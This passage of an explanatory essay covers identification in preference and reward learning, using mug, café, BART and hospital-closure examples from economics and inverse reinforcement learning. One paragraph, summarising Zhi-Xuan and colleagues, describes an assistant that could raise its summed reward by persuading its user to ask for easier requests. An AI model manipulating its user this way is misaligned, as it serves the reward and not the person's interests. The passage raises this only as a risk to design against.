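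The mug buyers in earlier sections put a weight of 0.05 on each minute that coffee stays hot and −0.1 on each dollar, so a minute is worth 50 cents to them. Suppose half of them don't read the prices in a survey. An analyst who assumes everyone read everything will estimate a price weight of roughly −0.05 and conclude that a minute is worth a dollar. A separate constant for each mug would contain the same error, because expensive mugs would look more popular in the survey than they will be in the shop.

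### Context and a stable preference

A moderate reply is that context changes how much an attribute matters, while the underlying preference, which is at a higher level than the attribute, stays the same. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot helping someone in a kitchen. The robot may pass over the stove when the stove is off, should keep some distance as it heats up, and should stay further away when it is on high. The person wants the same balance of safety and efficiency throughout, but an observer who recorded only distances would think the preference kept changing.

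Their method learns the effect of context separately from the preference:

1. The robot starts with a list of attributes, such as distance from the stove, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For one attribute at a time, it shows the person two situations and asks which respects that attribute better, or whether they are equal. The situations can differ in context, for instance in how hot the stove is.
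3. A small neural network learns from these answers to convert the raw attribute and the full situation into a new number between 0 and 1, called a calibrated feature. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, with the calibrated feature in place of utility.
4. The robot then asks which of two situations the person prefers overall, and learns one fixed weight for each calibrated feature.

For their simulated users, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote down the calibrated features that the robot should learn. If $d$ is the distance from the stove and $c$ is its heat, the stove feature is 1 whenever the stove is off. Otherwise it is

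$$(d+1)^2 + 2(c-1)^2 - 3$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

| Distance | Stove off | Half heat | Full heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the weight on this feature fixed at 1, moving from 0.8 to 1.0 is worth nothing when the stove is off, 0.26 at half heat and 0.76 at full heat.

The researchers compared this method with a standard one that learns a shared representation from several people's preferences at once. Each method first got 100 training questions when context affected one attribute and 300 when it affected all three, then learned new preferences from a few comparisons. After five comparisons in a task that involved carrying a block near a stove, the new method predicted 80 percent of unseen choices correctly, compared with 65 percent for the best version of the standard method. When context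 affected all three attributes, the lead shrank to between 4 and 9 percentage points, depending on the task.

Twelve people also taught the robot how stove heat and the sharpness of a utensil should affect the distances it kept. They rated, on a scale from 4 to 28, how well the result matched their wishes. The average rating was 12.3 for the raw attributes, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. They wanted different things. One person wanted the robot's hand to stay further from a hotter stove unless it was holding a spatula, and another wanted it to keep out of a circle around the stove whatever the context.

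None of this shows that preferences are stable. The simulated users were given fixed weights, and the twelve participants judged individual features, which doesn't test whether their trade-offs stayed the same across contexts. A better test would be to learn someone's weights with the stove off and use them to predict that person's choices with it on.

The reply also fits a hot stove better than it fits a preference reversal. The stove's heat gives a person a reason to keep away, and the person would say so. In a preference reversal, the experimenter asks for a price instead of a choice, but the bets stay the same. An engineer could add the type of question as one more context and fit both sets of answers, but the model would still not determine which set a robot should act on. Asking people to reconsider helps only sometimes. Of 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted with their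 reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after seeing how someone could exploit them, but two refused.

### What would be left for a reward learner

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems with a broad role, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another. A learner that doesn't know the reasons for the ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in a way the person would endorse.

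They propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, such as beauty or health, then weighs these evaluations against each other in a way that depends on the context, and finally acts on the result. Ana might always judge a thermos better for heat and her mug better for sentiment, but give more weight to heat on a train and to sentiment at home.

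The weighing may also fail to produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither and still not find them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country should decide the choice, but it may not. A reward function cannot represent this lack of ranking, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

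On this view, reward learning has a smaller role. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to trade quality against cost, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward can work there. The regularity of people's answers within each gambling task supports this. Beyond such tasks, a learner would have to find out what people mean by values like "helpful" and how they weigh them in different settings. Choices alone may not contain enough information for that, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest drawing on what language models have learned about such concepts from human writing.

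Calibrated features could partly serve this purpose, since they also separate judging an option in one respect from weighing the respects together. The disagreement is about the weights, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep fixed and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect to vary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that an attribute can stand in for a value. For example, judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Their case is mainly philosophical, and they report no experiment showing that values are more stable across contexts than the preferences people build from them.

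Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the simple fix of learning a separate reward for each context becomes dangerous if the rewards are added up. For example, an assistant that earns 0.9 for each easy request and 0.5 for each hard one has an incentive to raise its total by talking its user into asking for easier things. They suggest designing systems that rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences, though they say it is unclear how to build this at scale. For a general assistant that works with someone over a long period, they would make the target a standard of what a good assistant does, negotiated with the help of everyone affected, instead of the person's preferences.

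## Whether choices can tell the levels apart

Even if Ana values things at one fixed level, a complete record of her choices may not reveal it. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer among the candidates. That depends on which kinds of choices the learner sees, and more choices of one kind cannot make up for a missing kind.

One formula covers most readings of Ana's mornings:

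$$u_j = x_j \cdot b + a_j$$

Here $x_j$ lists the attributes of object $j$, $b$ lists the weight Ana puts on each attribute, and $a_j$ is the object-specific constant, which captures any value the listed attributes leave out. She values only the attributes if every constant is zero, and only the objects themselves if every weight is zero. The attributes can include how well an object serves a purpose, such as the number of minutes it keeps coffee hot.

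Now take any other list of weights $b'$ and set

$$a'_j = a_j + x_j \cdot (b - b')$$

Then $x_j \cdot b' + a'_j = x_j \cdot b + a_j$, so the utilities stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities in every choice set made from these objects. If the constants are free, any weights fit the data perfectly.

### Three mugs and a fourth

Setting the constants to zero removes that freedom but may still leave the weights undetermined. Suppose Ana gets a third mug, a large version of her green ceramic one. She still takes the small green mug over the white glass one on 88 percent of mornings. She takes the large green mug over the small one on 73 percent and over the glass one on 95 percent. These figures put the glass mug at 0, the small green one at 2 and the large green one at 3.

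Each row of the table reproduces all three percentages. The last column predicts how often she would take a small white ceramic mug over the white glass one.

| Weight on green | Weight on ceramic | Weight on large | Constants (glass, small green, large green) | White ceramic over white glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 88% |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 12% |
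| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 3 | 50%, if its own constant is 0 |

In the first three rows, Ana's choices determine only the sum of the weights on green and ceramic, because her green mugs are always ceramic and her other mug is neither. Another hundred green ceramic mugs would not separate the two weights. The weight on size is 1 in all three rows, because two of her mugs differ only in size. In the bottom row, where the constants are free again, her choices no longer determine even that weight, since the large mug's lead could come from its own constant rather than its size.

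Some new mugs are predictable anyway. A medium-sized green ceramic mug lies halfway between the two green ones, so in each of the first three rows it has a utility of 2.5 and Ana takes it over the glass mug 92 percent of the time. The same reasoning doesn't cover a white ceramic mug, because no weighted average of her three mugs is white and ceramic. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) prove a version of this rule that also covers choices with later consequences. They show that a forecast of what someone will do when given an additional option is safe only if that option's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of old ones. They compare this to forecasting demand for a new good, which is safe when the good's attributes are a combination of the attributes of goods already on sale.

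A mild assumption can also narrow a forecast to a range. If Ana dislikes neither green nor ceramic, her weight on ceramic is between 0 and 2, and she will take the white ceramic mug between 50 and 88 percent of the time. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop such bounds for dynamic choice models and show that the possible values of a single quantity form an interval. A fitted model normally gives only one number within the interval, so an assistant that reported the whole interval would be more honest about the uncertainty in its forecast for the white ceramic mug.

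### Choices that add information

The obvious way to separate green from ceramic is to offer mugs that have only one of the two attributes. If Ana takes a white ceramic mug over the white glass one 88 percent of the time, all the weight belongs to ceramic; if she takes it 73 percent of the time, half does. Adding a green glass mug gives the experimenter three utility differences for two weights, and the experimenter can use the extra one to check whether the effects of the two attributes add up.

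This works only if the new mugs' constants are unrelated to colour and material, but a white ceramic mug might also have an especially comfortable handle. To address this, experimenters can make several mugs for each combination and assign colour and material at random. The constants then have the same average in every group, apart from chance, so a difference between group averages measures the attribute's effect. Ana has never owned any of these mugs, so attachment does not affect her choices either.

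Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 kinds of mug, though if the effects add, eleven well-chosen kinds are enough in principle to estimate each one. A bigger limitation is that nobody can recombine attributes they have not thought of. If the ceramic mugs are all heavier, nobody can tell from the choices whether people are responding to the material or the weight.

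The same method can separate an attribute from the purpose it serves. A double-walled glass mug keeps coffee as hot as a ceramic one, so Ana will be happy with it if she wants hot coffee but not if she wants ceramic. The experimenter can also change Ana's beliefs about the mugs, without changing the mugs, by showing her measurements of how fast each one cools.

An exact copy, as in the copying-machine experiments, separates an object from its kind, even for an experimenter with a very poor list of attributes. To see why, split the constant into two parts:

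$$a_j = q_j + h_j$$

The first part, $q_j$, is the value of everything the list omits but a copy would share, such as the shape of the handle. The second, $h_j$, is attachment to this one object. When Ana chooses between her mug and a copy, the listed attributes and $q_j$ cancel, leaving only $h_j$. A look-alike from another maker, matched only on the listed attributes, instead tests whether she likes her mug's model for reasons the list omits.

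Removing an option doesn't help tell the levels apart when the choices come from one person who follows the logit rule. If the large green mug breaks, every row of the table predicts that Ana will divide her mornings 88 to 12 between the other two. Removal helps when many people with different tastes are choosing. Suppose 300 shoppers split evenly between a green ceramic mug, a white ceramic mug and a steel thermos. They may each have a separate liking for each product, or 200 of them may insist on ceramic without caring about colour while 100 insist on steel. If the shop stops selling the green mug, it will sell 150 white mugs and 150 thermoses in the first case, and 200 white mugs and 100 thermoses in the second.

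Asking shoppers for their second choice gives the same evidence without removing a product from the shelf. If they like each product separately, about half of those who chose the green mug will name the thermos next, but if they insist on ceramic, none will. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) applies the red and blue bus example to cars. If buyers liked each car separately, and a Yugo and a Mercedes had equal market shares, a rise in the price of a BMW would send equally many buyers to each. Second choices distinguish tastes for products from tastes for attributes that several products share, but they can't show whether a single buyer's devotion to one product is an attachment to that product or a taste for its design.

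Repeated choices by one person separate lasting tastes from noise. They are more informative when the options change between occasions, because each change to the shelf Ana chooses from is a small experiment. Similarly, Berry and colleagues found it much harder to estimate both the average taste for a car attribute and its spread across buyers from one year of market-wide sales than from twenty years in which the models kept changing.

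### Unobserved quality and the price of a car

Most researchers cannot redesign the products they study. Berry and colleagues worked out what to do with ordinary sales figures, and their method is a direct attempt to divide value between attributes and constants. They write the average utility of car $j$ across buyers as

$$\delta_j = x_j \cdot b - \alpha p_j + \xi_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the price, $\alpha$ is how much buyers dislike paying, and $\xi_j$ is unobserved quality, which corresponds to $a_j$ averaged over buyers. Unobserved quality includes style, prestige, reputation and past experience, as well as measurable features missing from the data.

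The method first recovers $\delta_j$ for every car, without modeling what determines it. In the plain logit model, $\delta_j = \ln s_j - \ln s_0$, where $s_j$ is the share of households that buy car $j$ and $s_0$ is the share that buy no new car. A car with a share of 0.1 percent in a year when 90 percent of households buy nothing has an average utility of about −6.8. When buyers weigh attributes differently from one another, no such formula exists. The method then starts from a guess for every $\delta_j$, calculates the shares those values imply, and raises $\delta_j$ for each car whose actual share is higher than the calculated one and lowers it for the others. Repeating this step provably always leads to the one set of values that matches the market.

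The second stage regresses these values on attributes and price. An ordinary regression fails because unobserved quality is correlated with price. Suppose two mugs are alike on every listed attribute, but one costs \$10 and the other \$20, and the more expensive one has a finer glaze that nobody recorded. If each extra dollar lowers a mug's value to buyers by 0.1 and the glaze raises it by 1, the mugs sell equally well, and the regression would estimate that price has no effect on buyers' choices.

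The remedy is to use instruments, which are variables that shift a product's price but are unrelated to its unobserved quality. Berry and colleagues use the attributes of the other cars on the market. A car with close rivals has to sell near its cost, while one without them can sell for more, and this part of the variation in price is unrelated to the car's own unobserved quality.

They applied the method to 2,217 observations of car models sold in the United States between 1971 and 1990. In the plain logit version, the weight on each \$1,000 of price was −0.089 without instruments and −0.216 with them. Adding instruments also raised the weight on air conditioning from slightly below zero to 1.29. Without instruments, the estimates implied that for 1,494 of the 2,217 observations, the seller could have raised the price and lost proportionally fewer sales. A profit-seeking firm would already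 have raised the price in those cases. With instruments, the number of such observations fell to 22.

In the same data, price, power, size, fuel cost and air conditioning explained only 39 percent of the variation in average utility in the ordinary regression. Berry and colleagues attribute the other 61 percent to unobserved characteristics, so an assistant that knew only the five observed attributes would miss more than half of what made one car more popular than another.

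Better data on individual buyers would not remove the difficulty. A researcher with such data can estimate a constant for every car, but that constant combines the value of the car's observed attributes and price with its unobserved quality. Berry and colleagues point out that separating these takes further assumptions. They assume that unobserved quality has the same average whatever the observed attributes are, which rules out the bottom row of the mug table, where the constants rise exactly where green and ceramic appear. They admit that if manufacturers choose a car's visible and invisible features together, the assumption holds only in special cases. If large cars are also better built, for example, the estimated value of size will include the value of the workmanship. The assumption also doesn't help separate attributes that always appear together, as green and ceramic do. That would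 take a car with one attribute but not the other, like the white ceramic mug.

### Constants that are partly free

So far the constants have been either free or zero. A learner can also treat them as probably small. Suppose it starts out believing that each constant comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $t^2$, and that each attribute weight comes from one with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. To keep the sums short, leave colour aside and fix the glass mug at 0. Ana's small green mug then has a utility of $b + a = 2$, where $b$ is her weight on ceramic. The learner's best estimates are

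$$\hat b = 2 \cdot \frac{s^2}{s^2 + t^2}, \qquad \hat a = 2 \cdot \frac{t^2}{s^2 + t^2}$$

The learner divides the credit among the parts in proportion to their prior variances. With $s^2 = 1$, this gives the values below. The last column uses the estimated weight and a constant of 0 for the new mug.

| $t^2$ | Weight on ceramic | Constant of the green mug | Her green mug over glass | White ceramic over glass |
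|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 88% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 88% | 60% |
| Very large | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |

The level of abstraction is now a matter of degree, set by $t^2$. The choices don't help select its value, because every row fits them equally well. Engineers often set a similar quantity without thinking of it as controlling the level of abstraction. Many training methods penalize the squares of a model's parameters, which in a linear model is equivalent to placing a normal prior on them.

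The estimate changes as Ana tries more objects. If she has tried $n$ ceramic mugs, and they lead the glass mug by 2 on average, the estimated weight becomes $2n/(n + t^2)$. With $t^2 = 4$, it is 0.4 after one mug, 1.4 after ten and 1.9 after a hundred. Constants unrelated to ceramic average out, leaving what all the mugs have in common. Once the learner has many objects, it can also estimate $t^2$ from how much Ana's liking varies between mugs with identical entries on the list. This is an advantage over guessing a level in advance, but if all hundred mugs are both green and ceramic, the learner still can't separate the weights for those two features.

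The estimate of $t^2$ does not separate two reasons why mugs with identical entries can differ in value: the list omits the shape of their handles, and Ana may be attached to some of them. If these two causes are independent, $t^2$ is the variance of $q_j$ plus the variance of $h_j$, and the spread shows only the total. Suppose her favourite has a constant of 2, and she has to choose between a perfect copy of it and a new mug with the same listed attributes and a constant of 0. She takes the copy 88 percent of the time if the constant is due entirely to the handle, but has no preference if it is due entirely to attachment. A learner with exactly the right $t^2$ could still mistake either case for the other.

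Lengthening the list of attributes gives a partial check. As an analyst adds handle shape, weight and glaze, the part of $t^2$ that comes from omitted attributes shrinks, while the part from attachment stays. The remaining $t^2$ is an upper limit on how much attachment varies, provided that a copy would share every added attribute. Adding "was a gift from her father" would account for some of the variation in attachment and make the limit too low.

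### Means, ends and the walk to the café

A similar problem arises with behaviour over time, where the same actions can fit a reward for reaching a goal or a reward for the steps towards it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the term "degeneracy" for the existence of many rewards that fit the same behaviour, and treats it as a central difficulty. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

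Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards each kind of data leaves indistinguishable. One family of changes comes up in most of their results. Potential shaping takes any function $\Phi$ of the state and replaces the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

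where $a$ is now the action taken and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Over a course of events, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel.

Suppose Ana walks to a café on Saturdays. Her reward is −1 for walking in either direction and 10 for the coffee, with no discounting. Let $\Phi$ be 6 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then 5 for walking there, 4 for the coffee and −7 for walking home without one. Under both rewards, going and having coffee totals 9, and going and leaving without it totals −2. Her Saturday choices therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, even though the original is positive only for coffee and the shaped one gives more for getting to the café than for the coffee.

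Then someone puts a good coffee machine in her kitchen. Coffee at home is worth 10 to her, and the outing is worth 9. A learner with the shaped reward that counts a coffee as 4 wherever she drinks it will compare 4 with 9 and keep sending her out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation for inverse reinforcement learning. Even a complete description of how a person with logit noise behaves in every state cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, and neither can unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories that start in the same state. Still more rewards fit if the person always chooses optimally and sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only to find the best behaviour in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit any one of these kinds of data lead to the same one. It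 can matter when the environment changes, as in the coffee machine example.

Comparisons between fragments of behaviour reveal much more about the reward. Suppose Ana chooses between the walk to the café, with nothing after it, and no event at all. She would pick the walk 27 percent of the time if it is worth −1 and 99 percent if it is worth 5. According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the whole reward, except for events that cannot happen. This result requires the noise in the choices to have exactly the logit form. A perfectly consistent judge would reveal less, because how often a judge picks the lower-valued option shows how far apart the two options are in value.

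It also assumes that people judge a fragment only by what happens in it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) doubt this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. If Ana is shown a clip of herself walking to the café and another of a whole morning at home, she may well pick the first because she expects to get coffee next. A learner that ignores this expectation will attribute the coffee's value to the walk. Similarly, someone who wants only to win at chess will usually prefer the clip in which their side captures the queen, and the learner may conclude that they want to capture queens for its own sake.

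Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its rewards plus $V(s_T)$, the value the person expects after its final state $s_T$. They assume that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and that the imagined future does not depend in the long run on where the clip ended. Under these assumptions, they prove that if a reward function and $V$ together fit all the comparisons, the reward function is correct, even if the person's expectations are wrong.

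Suppose Ana compares a clip in which she is already at the café with one in which she walks there from home. Both end at the café, so the expected coffee cancels and the comparison depends only on the walk. The clips must have different starting points, because if every clip began at home, adding $\Phi$ to the rewards and subtracting it from the expectations would again change nothing. A learner can therefore separate means from ends by asking about fragments, provided it has the right model of how people interpret them.

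Skalse and colleagues describe a second ambiguity that affects events with uncertain results. Say a bus takes Ana to the café half the time and to a park otherwise. Rewards of 10 for the café and 0 for the park average 5, and so do −90 and 100. Her decisions about the bus depend only on the average. If the bus company fixes the route so it always goes to the café, the ride is worth 10 under the first set of rewards and −90 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average value in the new one. Few learners would infer −90 in practice, because of the form of reward they assume. If the reward cannot depend on where an action leads, this ambiguity disappears.

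### Forecasts that survive

Economists who study choices over time reached similar conclusions by counting. With $A$ actions and $X$ states there are $AX$ payoffs to find, but the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so the data contain only $(A-1)X$ independent numbers. That leaves $X$ payoffs undetermined. The discount factor, which measures patience, is also unknown. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities alone cannot separate it from current payoffs. For example, Ana may walk to the café because she loves coffee or because she doesn't mind waiting for it.

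The usual fix is to set the payoffs of one option to zero. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) says this is harmless for one-off choices but not for choices with later consequences. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues give the example of firms entering and leaving a market. A researcher who sets the firms' fixed costs to zero will overestimate their profits, and must then overestimate the cost of entry and the scrap value on exit to explain why more firms don't enter. The model still fits perfectly, but if the researcher uses it to forecast the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, it predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect the money.

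Some forecasts come out the same under every fitting payoff function, so nobody needs to know which one is right. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which ones do:

- Adding a known sum to a payoff is safe, as with a fixed bonus for one action.
- Taking away an option is safe if the effects of the remaining actions stay the same.
- Changing some payoffs by a percentage is generally unsafe, because the result depends on how large they were.
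- Giving one group of people another group's payoffs is unsafe except in special cases.
- Changing what actions lead to is generally unsafe, unless the analyst can correctly assume more about the form of the payoffs.

The three economists tested whether this matters in practice using American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops and pay a cost to switch. An earlier model had set some switching costs to zero. The economists used data on land prices to estimate those costs instead, and rejected the zeros. Both versions gave the same forecast of how planting responds to a lasting rise in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a tax on fertilizer, they predicted effects in opposite directions.

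These results imply that safe forecasts cannot help an assistant learn the level. A forecast is safe because all the rewards that fit the observed choices imply it, so seeing it come true cannot favour one of them. For example, if those rewards all imply the same response from Ana when her favourite café closes, an assistant that correctly predicts her response learns nothing about whether she goes out for the coffee or for the café. It can learn this only from events it cannot yet predict.

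### Enough variation, and too little

The coffee machine in Ana's kitchen is such an event. If she has coffee at home on 73 percent of the Saturdays that follow, she wasn't going out for the walk. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch generalize this to people whose choices have logit noise. Observing choices made under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

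In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure how much each environment can reveal about the reward's weights. For every direction in which the weights might be wrong, they calculate how strongly the error would affect behaviour in that environment. If it would have no effect, no number of demonstrations there will help correct it. Their method first tries each available environment in turn, then returns to those that reveal most about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. However, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the engineers already know. It can learn how the weight divides between green and ceramic if both are listed as features, but it can't give any weight to heat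 retention unless that is listed too.

"Sufficiently different" is also a demanding condition. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study firms whose profits may depend on whether a rival is in the market. In their simplest case, with two states and one rival that is either in or out, a researcher needs to see the rival behave in three different ways. Entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would meet this requirement mathematically, but the researcher could learn almost nothing from them. If the differences between the patterns are ten times smaller, the researcher needs about a hundred times as much data, or ten thousand times as much if profits depend on two rivals jointly.

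If a mug's thick walls and hot coffee go together almost perfectly, making the few departures from that pattern ten times smaller also means that a learner needs a hundred times as many choices to separate the two. Large datasets have the same problem when their attributes rarely vary separately. Liu and Lin examined 2,204 quarterly records of American airline routes on which both American and Southwest appear, and Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of them. Even for the rival-dependent part of American's payoffs that these records measure best, the range of plausible values was 52.7 logit units wide, while American's observed behaviour varied over only 8.9. Narrowing the range of plausible values to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

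## How well attribute models predict choices among new or withdrawn options

A model can fit every past choice and still be wrong about an option nobody has had before. Researchers can test for this by fitting a model before the options change and comparing its forecasts with what people do afterwards. They can rarely do this, because options seldom change suddenly while everything else stays the same. The opening of a railway in San Francisco and the sudden closure of six American hospitals come close to meeting those conditions.

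### A train that nobody had ridden

McFadden's team surveyed commuters while BART, the San Francisco rail system, was still being built, and interviewed them again in 1975 after it opened. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, compares the forecast with the outcome, in percent of work trips:

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 |
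| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15 percent. The team's more accurate forecast seems to support the attribute view, but McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) describes a logit model fitted to the choices of 771 workers among driving alone, carpooling, taking a bus they walked to and taking a bus they drove to. The model weighted attributes such as cost and time, and a minute of walking counted as much as 2.7 minutes on board. Each way of travelling also had an object-specific constant for omitted attributes, such as comfort and the risk of crime.

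Train could calculate BART's travel times and walking distances, but he couldn't estimate a constant for a service nobody had ridden, so he used the bus constants. He gave BART reached by car the constant for buses reached by car, and BART reached on foot or by bus the constant for buses reached on foot. He therefore assumed that commuters would value BART exactly as they would value a bus with the same times and fares.

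His full results, again in percent, look much less impressive:

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The three BART rows add up to a forecast of 12.3 percent, which is closer to the official forecast of 15 percent than to the actual figure of 6.8 percent.

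Train then repeated the calculation without the option of walking to BART, leaving out the four people who had chosen it. McFadden's figures match this second calculation to the decimal. Leaving out an option is a legitimate way to check the rest of a logit model, because the ratios between the other options' predicted probabilities don't depend on it. But Train did it after seeing which forecast had failed, and the result no longer covers people who walk to BART. The sample was also small. The actual 6.2 percent represents 39 of 631 people, so chance alone could have moved it by about two points either way.

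The official forecast was also easy to improve on. In Don Pickrell's 1989 study of ten federally funded US rail projects, forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65 percent on average (described in Transfers Magazine, 2019).

### Which part of the forecast failed

Train first suspected that the red and blue bus problem caused the error, since the new model had five kinds of public transport where the old one had two. He tried two models in which people first choose between driving, carpooling and public transport, and only then choose a bus or train. These models overestimated public transport use by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the plain logit, so most of the error remained.

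He then checked whether people weighed the attributes of trains and buses differently. BART's trains were more comfortable and its platforms were mostly indoors, but many of its stations stood among car parks that were unpleasant to cross. In data from after BART opened, he found no significant difference in the weights on time on board, walking time or either kind of waiting. The data included so few BART riders that he could have missed a moderate difference.

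When Train estimated the constant for BART reached on foot, it was significantly below the zero he had copied from the bus. If all commuters were alike, it would have to be about −2.5 to lower the forecast from 7.5 percent to 0.6 percent. By the model's estimates, a constant that low would deter commuters as much as an extra 37 minutes of walking a day. Something missing from the list of attributes put people off walking to BART.

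Some of the remaining error came from bad data. Train's walking times to bus stops after the opening were based on a plan for 1980 with many more bus lines, so they were too short and made buses look too attractive.

In this test, the weights on attributes carried over from buses to trains, but the value of unlisted attributes did not. A constant copied from an old option can also be too low. According to the National Academies, new rapid bus services in Boston, Los Angeles and Vancouver attracted up to about 20 percent more riders than expected from their travel times and frequencies. McFadden's remedy is to ask people in advance what they would choose in carefully described hypothetical situations. The analyst must still decide how to set the constant. *On Fitting Mode Specific Constants in the Presence of New Options* discusses how to do this when the data include both real and hypothetical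 choices, and describes this as especially hard when the new option is a complete overhaul of an old one.

### Six hospitals that closed overnight

Forecasts should be easier when an option disappears, because people have already used the remaining options and the model has a constant for each. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) tested this on hospitals in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*. The US Federal Trade Commission, where the three economists work, uses such forecasts to judge whether two hospitals that want to merge are close substitutes.

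The study covered four disasters. The 1994 Northridge earthquake closed St. John's Hospital in Santa Monica, tornadoes destroyed Sumter Regional Hospital in rural Georgia and Moore Medical Center near Oklahoma City, and Superstorm Sandy closed NYU Langone, Bellevue and Coney Island hospitals in New York. In each case the damaged area was small compared with the area the hospital served, so most patients lost a hospital option but were otherwise little affected.

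The researchers measured what share of a closed hospital's patients went to each remaining hospital. If a hospital with 20 percent of local patients closes and a rival's share rises from 10 to 16 percent, 30 percent of the closed hospital's patients went to that rival. The researchers compared 94 such shares with forecasts from eight logit models fitted to admissions from before the disasters.

All eight models underestimated the share of patients going to the hospitals that took the most. In a model that groups patients by postcode, age and illness, the shortfall grew by 3.5 percentage points for every ten points a hospital gained. The fitted line implies a forecast of about 15 percent for a hospital that took 20 percent of patients, and about 28 percent for one that took 40 percent. Without elective admissions, which patients might have postponed after a disaster, the shortfall grew by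 4.3 points for every ten. The next table compares the models on non-elective patients.

| Models | Constant for each hospital | Travel time or location | Shortfall per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | About 6 |
| Two | No | Yes | About 6 |
| Five | Yes | Yes | A little over 4 |

The model with constants alone gives everyone in the area the same probability of going to a given hospital, wherever they live. The two models without constants describe a hospital by its attributes, such as its nursing levels and whether it trains doctors, so they miss any quality those attributes don't capture. Ignoring the differences between people made predictions worse by about the same amount as ignoring the unmeasured qualities of hospitals.

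Adding more detail about patients hardly improved predictions of how a closed hospital's patients would divide among the others. One of the five better models, which contains only the constants, travel time and its square, predicted this about as well as the more detailed models, though it was much worse at predicting where an individual patient would go.

### People who hate to travel, and people who follow their doctor

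The models predicted too few patients at nearby hospitals and too many at distant ones. Raval and colleagues suggest that people who used the closed hospital disliked travelling more than their neighbours did, for reasons not captured in the records.

A hypothetical town shows how differences in preferences affect these predictions. Hospitals A and B are close by and C is far away. Half the residents hate travelling, and 50 percent of them use A, 45 percent B and 5 percent C. Among the other half, the figures are 20, 20 and 60. Overall, B and C each have 32.5 percent of patients, so a logit model that treats everyone alike predicts that A's patients will split evenly between them if A closes. But 71 percent of A's patients hate travelling, and nine in ten of those will go to B, as will a quarter of the rest. B therefore gets 71 percent of A's patients.

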